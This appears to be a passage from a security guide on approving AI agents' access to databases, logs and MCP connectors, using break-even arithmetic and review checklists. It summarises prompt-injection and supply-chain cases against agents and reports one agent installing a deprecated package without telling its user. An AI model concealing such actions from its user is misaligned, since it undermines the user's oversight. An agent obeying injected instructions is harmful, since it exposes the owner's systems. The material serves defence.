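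|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes or corrupts data beyond recent backups | 0.05% | $500,000 | $250 |
| Customer records leak | 0.2% | $120,000 | $240 |
| A wrong update takes a few days to repair | 5% | $3,000 | $150 |

The total is $640 a month. The two smaller events account for more than half of it, so an owner who thinks only about the disaster can underestimate the cost. The sum is correct even if the events tend to happen together, as long as nobody counts the same damage twice.

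The difficulty is that the middle column is guesswork. Break-even probability lets the owner turn the calculation around and ask how likely the disaster would have to be before the connection stopped paying:

break-even probability = monthly value ÷ worst credible loss

If write access is worth $2,000 a month and the worst credible loss is $500,000, granting access breaks even when the chance of that loss is 2,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.4% a month, or about once in 21 years. The owner then only has to judge whether the true probability is higher or lower.

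This is slightly too generous because it leaves out the smaller events. With their $390 subtracted first, write access breaks even at about 0.32%. The remaining examples leave out the smaller events to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Why the choice of form matters more than yes or no

The shop could instead give the agent a masked read-only replica of the database. Suppose this is worth $1,600 a month, because the agent can still investigate problems but a developer has to apply the corrections. If the masking misses something, the worst credible loss is $40,000. The replica breaks even when the chance of that loss is 1,600 ÷ 40,000 = 4% a month.

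Both forms of access may pass the yes-or-no test, so they also need to be compared with each other. Write access adds $400 of value a month and $460,000 to the worst possible loss. If the worst loss is equally likely under both forms, write access is worth adding only if the chance of that loss is below 400 ÷ 460,000, or about 0.087% a month. That is once in 1,150 months, or about 96 years.

| Chance of the worst loss per month | Write access, value minus expected loss | Masked replica, value minus expected loss |
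|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1,750 | $1,580 |
| 0.087% | $1,565 | $1,565 |
| 0.2% | $1,000 | $1,520 |
| 0.4% | $0 | $1,440 |
| 1% | −$3,000 | $1,200 |

At 0.2%, an owner who asks only whether write access is worth having will approve it for an apparent gain of $1,000 a month, when the replica would have gained $1,520. Between 0.087% and 0.4%, an owner using this yes-or-no test will approve the worse option. We suspect this mistake is common, since a narrow form of access often keeps most of the value, and the last few hundred dollars of value can come with most of the risk.

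The two probabilities are unlikely to be equal in practice. An agent that can write has more ways to do harm, which favours the replica further. If the chance of a loss is p<sub>w</sub> with write access and p<sub>r</sub> with the replica, write access is better only when

p<sub>w</sub> < 0.08% + 0.08 × p<sub>r</sub>

Even if the replica leaked once every 100 months on average, write access would have to cause its worst loss in fewer than 0.16% of months. The answer therefore changes little even if the shop badly misjudges how often the replica leaks.

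The $400 calls for more caution because it is the difference between two uncertain estimates. If write access is worth $1,500 a month more than the replica, the threshold rises to about 0.33%. If it is worth no more than the replica, write access isn't justified at any probability.

### Can a clean record supply the probability?

A shop's own record without incidents is too short to show that a loss is this rare. After n months without an incident, the highest monthly probability compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. For twelve clean months, the exact figure is about 22%. To show that the probability is below 0.087% a month, the shop would need about 3,450 clean months. A hundred similar shops could collect those in just under three years, if they all used the same agent in the same way throughout and reported incidents honestly.

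Twelve months without an incident are therefore no evidence that write access is safe enough. They don't establish that the replica stays under its 4% monthly limit either, which would take about 75 months without an incident. But that is much easier to believe, because a 4% limit allows a serious leak about every two years. A wide margin like this helps more than a careful estimate of the probability.

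Using expected loss also assumes that the company will stay in business long enough for losses and gains to average out. A large retailer with many such connections can treat a $500,000 loss as a cost of business. If the same loss would close the shop, its owners won't receive the gains from the following 1,149 good months. They could reasonably refuse write access even at 0.05%, where it comes out ahead in the table, or at least ask what insurance against the loss would cost.

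### Six systems at one shop

Suppose the shop is considering six connections and assumes each has a 0.5% monthly chance of its worst credible loss, or about once in 17 years. The log figure comes from the earlier example, and the other figures are invented for this one.

| System | Form of access | Monthly value | Worst credible loss | Break-even per month | Value minus expected loss | Decision |
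|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Masked read-only replica | $1,600 | $40,000 | 4% | $1,400 | Connect |
| Log search | Read-only, payment error log | $1,335 | $30,000 | 4.5% | $1,185 | Connect |
| Staging database | Read and write, invented data | $900 | $6,000 | 15% | $870 | Connect |
| Issue tracker | Read and comment, staff only | $600 | $2,000 | 30% | $590 | Connect |
| Deployment account | Release reviewed versions | $1,500 | $400,000 | 0.38% | −$500 | Don't connect |
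| Secrets store | Read | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Refuse |

The customer database ranks first because the shop is approving a masked copy, and the live database would rank much lower. The secrets store holds the keys to other systems, so it fails the first refusal test regardless of its value.

Ranking the connections by break-even probability almost reverses the order and puts the issue tracker first. If the shop trusted its 0.5% estimate and had time to set up only one connection, it would start with the replica. If it had little idea of the probability, it would do better to start with the issue tracker and the staging database, which remain worthwhile even if the true probability is 20 times its estimate.

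The shop also has to check the four connections together. The logs and the replica both hold private data and customer-written text, so a session that uses them shouldn't be able to write or send anything. The staging database and the issue tracker belong in a separate session, and staff shouldn't paste customers' messages into the tracker's issues. The logs and the replica may also provide some of the same value.

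Two changes show how much these decisions depend on the assumptions. In the first, the shop decides that 0.5% was too pessimistic and uses 0.2% instead. In the second, an engineer finds that the masking misses phone numbers and addresses in delivery notes, so the replica's worst credible loss rises from $40,000 to $400,000.

| Assumptions | Deployment account | Customer database replica |
|---|---|---|
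| Original | −$500, don't connect | $1,400, connect |
| Probability of 0.2% | $700, connect | $1,520, connect |
| Masking fails | −$500, don't connect | −$400, don't connect |
| Both changes | $700, connect | $800, connect |

The other decisions stay the same. A small change in a number that nobody can measure is enough to make the deployment account pass, so we wouldn't connect it based on the 0.2% figure. The shop could look for a version of the connection with a wider margin, such as letting the agent prepare a release that a person starts. It could also rehearse undoing a bad release. If rehearsing cut the worst credible loss to $100,000, the connection would break even at 1.5% and pass under either probability.

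The masking failure moves the replica from first place to rejection, and the shop can check for that failure before connecting anything. In the last row, where both changes apply, write access to the live database would be worth $1,000, ahead of the badly masked copy at $800. Repairing the masking is more sensible than granting that access, and it brings the replica back to $1,520.

### How cautious should the starting point be?

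*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six national cyber agencies, takes the most restrictive position. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

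The agencies argue that security practices, tests and standards for agents are still immature. Until these improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. The shop's calculation already includes all three, because the worst credible loss accounts for both impact and what someone can restore. An owner who lowers a connection's score again for being irreversible would count irreversibility twice.

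For the shop, following the agencies' advice amounts to assuming a high probability. At 5% a month, the log connection would lose $165 and the replica $400, so the shop would keep only the staging database and the issue tracker, which both arguably count as low-risk and non-sensitive. If the shop's original estimate of 0.5% was right, following the agencies' rule would cost it about $2,585 a month. Masking the customer details in the logs as well might recover much of that, because two well-masked sources might qualify as non-sensitive.

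The rest of the guidance is less absolute than the headline advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend temporary credentials for privileged actions, human approval for high-impact ones, and a phased rollout in which access grows as people learn the agent's limits. These measures would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work, so we read the headline as advice on where to begin. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. If an ordinary script could attach the relevant error to each payment ticket, the log connection would lose much of its value.

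A second position is to allow many connections but keep each one narrow. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, tells organisations to assess risk by how much an agent can do, how reversible its actions are and how autonomously it works, and to limit its access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage. According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, its framework has organisations first decide whether a use is suitable. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, mentions agents that update a customer database or make a payment, which are more serious uses than sorting issues. IMDA expects organisations to adopt agents "with greater confidence" if they manage the risks properly.

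Companies whose services agents connect to generally seem to favor narrower access too. GitHub prefers apps with restricted tokens, and Railway prefers its own connector. Both companies benefit when customers connect agents, but their advice is consistent with weighing value against exposure, which usually favors the narrower connection.

This position has a weakness, because many narrow connections can add up to a wide one. Surapani and colleagues also favour deciding on each action over granting broad trust in advance. They reviewed 89 sources and found that limiting what an agent can accumulate across permitted requests is one of the main unsolved problems. For example, a hundred permitted lookups may reveal a whole customer list. A team that connects everything narrowly therefore still needs the fourth step of the procedure.

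The third position is to give the agent whatever permissions its operator has. Many coding agents work this way when run on a developer's laptop, but we haven't found an organisation that defends it as a general rule. Amazon came closest after the Kiro incident, when it blamed the engineer's misconfigured role, not the agent's use of it. On that argument, the company should fix the role whether or not an agent uses it.

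Running the agent with its user's own permissions requires no new accounts and limits the agent to what one accountable person could do. It can also be safer than giving the agent a powerful identity of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent had held only that insider's permissions, it could not have deleted the logs.

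But a person's permissions cover their whole job, and the agent's task is usually a small part of it. Surapani and colleagues want an agent's authority limited to what the person delegated for the task, which is often far less than the person holds. The agencies also warn that controls designed for people don't always work for agents. At the shop, a senior engineer's login might well include write access to production and the secrets store, so the agent would inherit one connection whose exposure outweighs its value and another that the shop refuses outright.

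We think the second position is the best default, but that teams new to agents should use the agencies' starting point. These teams can connect the systems with the highest break-even probabilities first and add others as they build margins and backups.

### What do risk scores leave out?

A company with hundreds of connections may not want to estimate losses for each one, and several groups have published scores meant to rank them faster. The best known is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. AIVSS rates a security weakness in an agent from 0 to 10. The current version dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

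The assessor starts with the weakness's score under CVSS, the standard 0–10 scale for the severity of software flaws. Ten features of the agent then push the score upward, including its autonomy, tools, memory and ability to change identity. Each feature counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The calculation is:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

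In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps and uses administrator credentials from an earlier session. The CVSS score is 8.7, the features add up to 8, and the default multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is (10 − 8.7) × (8 ÷ 10) × 0.97, or about 1.0, which raises the score to 9.7. With strong, tested protections, the mitigation factor would be 0.67 and the score would fall to 6.5.

The score's threat multiplier reflects how mature an attack is. It is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown how, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The multiplier isn't a probability, so it doesn't estimate how often an attack will succeed against a particular shop or how often an agent will cause the same damage by mistake. The score also has no term for the connection's value, so an owner can't use it to judge whether $2,000 a month justifies the exposure.

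OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It warns that the scores only give an ordering, that they shouldn't be averaged, and that a one-point difference doesn't correspond to any fixed financial loss. It also tells assessors to treat scores in the same severity band as equal. All ten of its worked examples score between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are in the top band, so those seven are tied under OWASP's rule.

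The limit on mitigation is a particular problem when comparing forms of access. Even the strongest protections can lower an AIVSS score by only a third, a limit that OWASP calls provisional. In the shop's example, replacing write access with the masked replica cuts the worst credible loss by 92%. The mitigation factor alone can't account for a reduction that large, though an assessor could capture more of it by recalculating the CVSS score for the replica. The tools feature has a similar gap because it counts read-only tools as 0. Read access to the secrets store would add nothing to that feature's score, although the shop refuses that connection outright.

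Scores also depend on the version of the formula. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS and agent scores. This gave one threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 a combined score of 6.3, in the medium band. Under version 0.8, the same threat would score at least 8.9 before mitigation, at the top of the high band, and almost any uplift would make it critical.

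*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses a different scheme to rate agent skills, which are packaged instructions that people share. A language model scores each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, and the formula gives irreversibility a weight of 1.5 and the spread of damage a weight of 2. A skill that scored 3 on irreversibility and data sensitivity but 0 on the rest would get 3.3 out of 10 overall and count as "benign". That is defensible for finding malicious skills, because neither property is itself an attack, but irreversibility may matter most to an owner worried about a mistaken deletion.

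*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) uses the common method of multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 3. A rare disaster (1 × 3) and a frequent nuisance (3 × 1) both score 3, which counts as medium risk. The paper uses the product only to look up a category, not as a measurement. But someone reading a summary of the results would see the same rating for a rare loss of the customer database and frequent mislabelling of a few issues.

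In a tool score, many harmless tools can also outweigh a few dangerous ones. *Recursive Governance* (2026) ranks 17 simulated agents at a financial firm, and gives an agent with 60 read-only tools the maximum tool score of 20, but the agent that executes trades only 13. The trading agent still ranks high overall, with the top score among the agents described as handling trades and credit, because the full formula includes more than tools.

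*CORTEX* (2025) estimates uncertainty by drawing 1,000 random values for the inputs and reporting the spread of the results. For an AI system's failures to pass problems to a person, the median is 0.542 and the 90th percentile is 0.556. This narrow spread depends on the input distributions, which the researchers chose. An owner who doesn't know whether a deletion will happen once in 10 years or once in 200 needs to use an input range that wide, and the results will then vary widely too.

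Attempts to price access have met this problem for decades. Parkinson and colleagues recount a 2004 proposal for US intelligence agencies to ration risk in tokens, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document electronically for a day. Later researchers found that assigning a cost to every task was an obstacle. Parkinson and colleagues say their prices are neither probabilities nor estimates of loss. Their example weights writing three times as heavily as reading, but at the shop the worst loss from write access is 12.5 times the worst loss from the replica.

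We would still use a scheme like AIVSS as a checklist, because its ten features include some an owner could easily forget, such as memory that persists between sessions. It can also help an owner decide what to change. In one example, a weakness with a CVSS score of 2.1 rises to 7.1 because of the agent around it, and OWASP advises restricting the agent before working on the flaw. OWASP is also developing decision trees to go with the scores. These may suit this kind of choice better, since a tree can start with the reasons to refuse a connection.

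When deciding on a particular credential, the owner can record the monthly value, the worst credible loss and the break-even probability beside any score. If someone later disputes the approval, they can argue about whether a $500,000 loss is likely to happen more than once in 96 years, which is easier to discuss than whether the connection deserves a 6.5 or a 9.7.

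## What should be reviewed before access is granted?

The shop estimated the worst credible loss from its log connection at $30,000, assuming that the credential can read only the payment error log and that the session can't send data out. If either assumption is wrong, the estimate doesn't apply to the connection the shop is about to create, so someone has to check both assumptions before issuing the credential.

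A review should cover the connected system, the credential, the connector and the agent's environment. It should not rely on product labels or anyone's memory as evidence.

| Part | Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Connected system | What data does it hold, and who can write text into it? | A sample of recent records, with the source of each field |
| | Which operations can nobody undo? | An attempt to reverse each one on a disposable copy |
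| | Can the company recover the data? | A dated restore from a backup that the agent's credential can't touch |
| Credential | What does it permit? | The results of trying forbidden operations on a disposable copy |
| | When does it expire, who owns it, and what name do the logs show? | The issuer's record, and a test request found in the logs |
| | How long does revocation take? | A timed revocation |
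| Connector | Who maintains it? | A link from the connected service's own documentation, and recent releases |
| | Which tools does it offer? | A saved list of names, descriptions and parameters |
| | What code does it run? | A lock file, and matching package lists from two fresh installations |
| Surroundings | Where can the session send data? | A failed attempt to reach an outside address |
| | Which other credentials can the agent use? | A search made under the agent's own account |
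| | What can start another connector? | The project's settings files and the company's central settings |

A connection that can at worst mislabel a few issues doesn't need all of this. Write access to a production system does.

### The connected system

You can't tell what logs contain from a name such as "application logs", so their owner can read a sample of recent records and note how sensitive each field is and whether outsiders can write to it.

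Operations other than deletion can also be irreversible. Nobody can recall a sent email, or a published package that someone has already downloaded. A settings change can also destroy data later. If an agent shortens a log store's retention period, the store may delete older entries that night.

A backup dashboard usually shows that a job ran, not that anyone can use the result. To find out, an engineer can do the following:

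1. Restore the latest backup into an empty system, never over the live one.
2. On a disposable copy with its own backups, use a credential with the agent's proposed permissions to try to delete the data and the backups.
3. Compare the restored data with the live system, including the number of records and the date of the newest one, and check that the application runs on it.
4. Write down how long the restore took and how old the newest record was.

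The second step would have exposed the backup problem at PocketOS. The fourth lets the reviewer quantify the worst credible loss. If backups run once a day and a restore takes six hours, the shop could lose up to a day of orders and be closed for six hours. A restore matters less for a read-only connection, but the reviewer must first confirm that the connection is read-only.

### Trying what the credential should refuse

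Crane could have found out what his domain-name token permitted by creating the same kind of token in a throwaway account and trying to delete a test volume with it.

The reviewer first lists the actions the task requires and the actions the credential should not allow. The second list should include reading a neighbouring project, deleting data, creating another credential and sending data elsewhere. The reviewer then sets up a disposable copy of the system with invented data, issues a credential with the same settings, and tries every action on both lists.

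A request can fail for reasons other than permissions, such as when the record to be deleted doesn't exist, so the reviewer should repeat each refused request with an administrator's credential and confirm that it then succeeds. The credential used on the copy also must not be able to reach real data. If a token covers a whole account, the copy needs a separate account, because otherwise one mistyped name could make the test affect real data. On the live system, the reviewer can compare the role's settings with those on the copy and try a few forbidden reads, but should never try a forbidden deletion.

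Reviewers should run the test both through the connector and directly on the connected system, because the two may enforce different limits. In *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, Lawrence (2026) audits a connector from her own company, Apollo, against a list of ten common risks. By default, this connector offers no tools that write. But it checks a caller's token against one list of scopes for the whole server, and any token that passes can call any tool. A team can require separate scopes for each operation, but the team has to turn this on and maintain the scopes by hand. With the default settings, a reviewer who gets the right result from one tool has learned little about what the same token can do with the others.

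The reviewer should also test revocation. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the standard neither requires tokens to expire nor specifies how to revoke them, so each connector may behave differently. The reviewer can have a script repeat a harmless read every few seconds, revoke the test credential, and note when the reads start to fail. If the reads still work for an hour after revocation, the owner has to assume that an attacker with a revoked credential could also use it for that long.

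Revoking a token takes longer when many people share it. Errico and colleagues describe organisations that give all their employees the same token. Replacing it means changing every user's settings, which they consider infeasible for a large team. Every action also appears in the logs under the same name. We would ask for a named owner who can revoke the credential and a second person who can do it when the owner is away.

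The reviewer should look for the test requests in the connected system's own logs, because the connector's records may not be enough to reconstruct an incident. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only basic operational details.

### Is anyone maintaining the connector?

A developer who asks an agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" lets the agent choose the package. Glow Labs, the research group of a security company, studied transcripts of coding sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned connectors. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data. In the rest, the user asked for the old package. The study covered only sessions with an abandoned connector, so the 98% doesn't show how often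 agents choose one.

In the GitHub example, the agent chose an old reference version from Anthropic instead of GitHub's own connector. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these reference connectors. The worst is in a connector that controls a web browser. An injected instruction can make the agent run any command on the machine, even though the developer approved only web browsing. The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report because they had archived the code in May 2025, and they will not publish a fix there. Nobody has reported an attack that uses the flaw.

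The abandoned packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. One machine can download a package many times, so far fewer machines are probably affected, but people and agents clearly still use these packages. A warning may not help much. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, the browser connector's page, *@modelcontextprotocol/server-puppeteer*, is headed "This package has been deprecated", but the package still installs. In one session that Glow Labs examined, the agent looked up a package, received the same warning, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

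A person should choose the connector. Help Net Security recommends using the service owner's connector where one exists, approving only one connector per service, and checking whether the registry marks it as deprecated. The NSA also advises organisations to choose supported projects.

The reviewer has to check the publisher as well as the name. OSV's *MAL 2026 5476*, an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes a package called `mcp-server-fetch`, a name that coding agents commonly request. When installed, the package sends the computer's name and the current folder to an outside address. Its publisher calls it a security research experiment, but someone with worse intentions could have registered the name. A listing in the official MCP registry doesn't show that a package is safe either. According to Errico and colleagues, a publisher only has to prove control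 of a code repository or a domain name, and nobody reviews the code.

The reviewer should check the list of tools closely, because one general tool can do more than a dozen specific ones. Errico and colleagues contrast a tool that runs any database query with one that returns the revenue for a given month. The reviewer can test the revenue tool almost completely, but the limits of the query tool depend on the database account. Most hosts automatically enable new tools that a connector adds, so the reviewer should save a copy of the list. A connector on someone else's server can change without the team installing an update, so someone should regularly compare its current list with the saved one.

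### Does a pinned connector always run the same code?

Teams often "pin" a connector by naming an exact version in the settings, so that it can't change without their knowledge. But a connector is usually a small program that relies on dozens of other packages, and these can still change.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes an extreme example that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found in the company's lab. A connector fixed to one release ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the ones that handle encryption and login tokens. The launcher installed the right release each time but ignored the project's list of approved package versions. Whenever it rebuilt the connector's environment, it installed current versions from the public registry instead.

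The connectors on that workstation made over 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. An attacker who took over any of the packages those connectors relied on could have used the same access. Malicious releases sometimes stay in a registry for only minutes or hours, but a launcher that regularly fetches new packages may install one in that time.

Corelight then reviewed 35 connectors from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches packages from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or build. The sample wasn't random, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. Lagermann also says every administrator he has asked used at least one such connector, but he doesn't say how many he asked.

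Locked installation prevents these changes. A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including the ones that other packages need. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* explains that a well-designed lock file also records a hash calculated from each package's contents. If someone replaces the contents but keeps the version number, the hash no longer matches. This only works if the installer uses the lock file, and the installer in Corelight's lab didn't. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-SUPPLY-01*, a draft checklist, therefore asks for evidence that the installation verifies the hashes. A reviewer can test this by changing one hash in a spare copy of the lock file, which should make the installation fail.

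Comparing the installed packages after two launches is also useful, but only if someone clears the stored environment in between. Most launches in Corelight's lab reused a stored environment, so two launches in a row would usually have looked identical. For connectors written in Python, Help Net Security's *Open-source MCP server monitoring for Python apps* (2026) describes a free sensor that records the file path and hash of every module the program loads, with the version where available. The free edition doesn't block anything.

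Corelight locked five connectors and started them 457 times over the next two weeks. Their package lists never changed.

The drawback is that locked code becomes outdated. When Corelight locked one connector, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages affected security. A team that locks a connector and doesn't update it may end up running the kind of unpatched code that Glow Labs found.

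Someone therefore has to update the lock file. Every night, Lagermann checks the connectors he maintains for known vulnerabilities, and he updates any affected one the next morning. Under its *Supply-chain security* policy, the open-source monitoring project OpenTelemetry waits before adopting a new release, because registries can take a few days to remove malicious ones. It adopts fixes for known vulnerabilities without waiting. We think this is a good rule for connectors too, and the approval should name the person who applies it.

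### What else is within the agent's reach?

Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) describes a free program that runs each connector in a container, an isolated environment with few permissions, so that connectors don't inherit the machine's credentials. To check who makes each request and keep an audit trail, the team would need a second project to link ToolHive to its login and monitoring systems.

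The reviewer should run the checks where the agent runs its commands, under the same account, because a container around the connector doesn't confine an agent that runs commands directly on the developer's laptop. They can list the names of environment variables, look for credential files and test whether each command-line tool is logged in. They can also try to open a harmless outside address. If the approval depends on the session being unable to send data, that attempt should fail.

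The project the agent works on can also start connectors that nobody reviewed. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* covers a study by the security company Adversa AI and reports that Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI all read settings files inside a project and can start the connectors those files name. The developer sees one question about trusting the project, with "yes" as the default. Once the developer accepts, a connector from a stranger's repository can run with the developer's permissions before the model has done anything.

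The four tools word the question differently. Gemini CLI lists the connectors by name, while Copilot CLI doesn't mention them. Claude Code used to warn that a project could run code this way and offered to open it with MCP disabled, but newer versions have dropped that choice.

Anthropic reviewed Adversa AI's findings and decided that they did not describe a vulnerability. Under Anthropic's rules, a user who agrees to trust a folder has agreed to everything in it, including its connectors. Adversa AI accepts that the decision belongs to the user but doubts that the trust prompt gives the user enough information to make it.

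The dispute doesn't change much for the log store's owner, because someone else presses the key. The owner can ask whether the company uses Claude Code's managed settings. Administrators can use these to turn off automatic approval of project connectors on every machine, and users can't override them. Adversa AI's technology chief says his company rarely sees organisations use them this way.

When Claude Code runs on a build server through Anthropic's official GitHub Action, nobody is present to approve a connector, and there may be no approval prompt. An outside contributor's pull request could then start a connector that can read any keys the build can. We would not let an agent open outsiders' changes in a build that holds deployment keys.

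### How Microsoft approves a connector

Microsoft has published an account of how it reviews MCP connectors for internal use. The connector's owner first declares what it does, which kinds of data it touches, how callers log in, where it runs and who is on call for it. Microsoft calls this declaration a contract and checks the connector against it at each later step.

Static checks come next. The connector's list of capabilities has to match the contract, its tokens have to be short-lived and narrowly scoped, and its code can't contain credentials. The owner must also supply a complete list of the connector's software packages, which have to be up to date.

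The reviewers then test the connector the way an agent would use it. They save its tool descriptions, probe it for prompt injection, and check that it can contact only approved addresses. They also confirm that destructive actions trigger a request for the user's consent. Microsoft publishes the connector in its internal registry only after security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews. If a tool's description later changes, the connector goes back for review.

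Some of this is still planned. Microsoft says it is "working toward" complete logs of tool calls and describes automatic detection of unknown connectors as a goal. It reports faster reviews and fewer unapproved connectors, but gives no figures.

We would borrow the contract and the comparison with it, because they let a later reviewer check an approval. Microsoft looks at a token's scope, but we would also try forbidden operations with the token and restore a backup, two tests its account doesn't mention. We would give the consent requests less weight than Microsoft does, because testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

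Pinterest's process is similar but exempts one-off experiments. Every other connector needs an owning team, an entry in the internal registry and a review, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026), which quotes the company's own post. The review also decides which groups of employees may use the connector, and Pinterest's network software enforces that decision, according to a second sysdesign-wiki page. This seems better than approval without enforcement, since the conditions apply even if nobody remembers them. The exemption is risky because an experiment with a production credential can do as much damage as a permanent connection.

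### Findings that should stop approval

Most problems lead to a condition, such as switching off a tool. We would stop the approval, at least until someone fixes the problem, if the review finds any of the following:

- The credential performs an operation that it should refuse.
- The connection, or the session that will use it, fails one of the three refusal rules described earlier.
- Nobody can say who owns the credential, or it keeps working after revocation.
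- The connector has no active maintainer, or the reviewer can't establish who publishes it.
- The connector fetches unreviewed code when it starts.
- The agent's environment contains a credential that is broader than the one under review.

Developers' laptops will often hold a broader credential that the agent can also use. Narrowing the new credential doesn't help in that case, so the team has to remove the broader one or run the agent somewhere else.

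### The log connection, from request to decision

The shop's payments team asks for read-only access to the payment error log so that its coding agent can investigate failed payments. The details below are invented.

The reviewer reads 200 recent entries and finds customers' email addresses, order numbers and text that visitors typed. Six also contain login tokens, so the application's developers stop recording tokens and revoke the ones found. The log store copies its contents to a separate account every night, and an engineer restores one day's entries in 40 minutes.

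The log store's settings page offers a role called "Viewer". The reviewer creates a credential with this role on a disposable store and tries six operations.

| Operation | Should it work? | "Viewer" role | Custom role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the payment error log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search the login log | No | Yes | No |
| Delete an entry | No | No | No |
| Shorten the time entries are kept | No | No | No |
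| Create an alert that sends entries to an outside address | No | Yes | No |
| Create another credential | No | No | No |

The "Viewer" role can't change log entries, but it can read every log and send entries out by creating an alert. The log store's servers would deliver that alert, so blocking the agent's internet access wouldn't prevent the leak. The reviewer stops the approval, and an administrator creates a custom role that passes all six tests. Revocation takes effect after four minutes.

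The log store's vendor maintains the connector, which offers nine tools. The agent needs two, so the team turns off the others. The connector would fetch new packages at every launch if installed by the vendor's instructions, so an engineer installs it from a lock file instead and confirms that an altered hash makes the installation fail.

The payments team had planned to run the agent on a laptop, but the reviewer finds a GitHub login with full access there. So the team moves the agent to a container that can reach only the log store and the model. A test connection from the container to an outside address fails. Central settings also prevent project files from starting other connectors.

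The owner then writes down the decision:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the cause of failed payments. Answering customers is not included. |
| Access | Search the payment error log with the custom role. Each token lasts eight hours. |
| Value and exposure | Worth $1,335 a month. Worst credible loss $30,000, break-even 4.5% a month. |
| Conditions | The session can't write to other systems or send data out. The window that shows its answers doesn't load images from the web. |
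| Connector | Two tools, locked packages. A named engineer checks for security fixes every working day. |
| Owner | The head of payments, with the on-call engineer as deputy. Either can revoke access. |
| New review | After a change to the model, the tools, the role, the agent's environment or the task, or if the owner leaves. |
| Approved | 7 October 2026 |
| Expires | 7 January 2027 |

On 7 January the program that issues the tokens stops issuing them unless the owner has renewed the approval. The renewal can be short if nothing has changed. The reviewer repeats the six operations, compares the tools with the saved list, and tries the outside address again.

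## Which systems that are already exposed should be checked first?

The reviewer of the shop's log connection found a GitHub login with full access on the laptop where the agent was going to run. Nobody had requested that login for an agent, and the reviewer found it only because the payments team had asked for something else. Most teams start with a lot of access like this. They rarely have time to fix everything at once, so they have to list it and then choose an order.

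### Listing what agents can already reach

Seven places account for most of it. Someone should search them wherever an agent runs commands, under the account the agent uses.

| Place | How to list it | What people often miss |
|---|---|---|
| Connector settings | Open each agent's settings files, both the user's and each project's | Passwords in the command that starts a connector |
| Environment variables | Print the names without the values | Variables that a startup file sets for every program |
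| Tokens in files | Look for `.env` files, SSH keys, and cloud and package-registry settings | Copies in build output and editor caches |
| Logged-in command-line tools | Run each tool's status command, such as `gh auth status` for GitHub | A second account or cloud profile |
| Saved approvals | Read the rules that let the agent run commands without asking | Rules that contain a password or allow a whole family of commands |
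| Build servers | List the builds an outsider can trigger and the secrets each one receives | Agents that review outsiders' pull requests |
| Listening connectors | List open ports on each machine, and scan the company's public addresses from outside | Connectors that accept anyone on the local network |

Environment variables are a good place to start, because Astrix Security found that 79% of the API keys in its sample of open-source connectors were passed through them. Trail of Bits found that official connectors for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab take credentials from environment variables or command-line arguments, which often come from a settings file.

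Many local connectors don't use the network, but a careless setting can open those that do to other machines. ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities* reports that the security company Backslash found hundreds of connectors that accept requests from anyone on the same local network, such as other customers in a café. In a list of open ports, 127.0.0.1 means only programs on the same machine can connect, and 0.0.0.0 means other machines can too.

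A person or an ordinary script should search for credentials, because any that the agent finds may end up in its context. Attackers already use agents for this kind of search. Ganesan describes malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, that used the AI command-line tools on victims' machines to collect 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

For each credential, the inventory should record the system it opens, what it permits, when it expires, who owns it and where the copies are. It shouldn't contain the credential itself, since the last four characters are usually enough to match copies.

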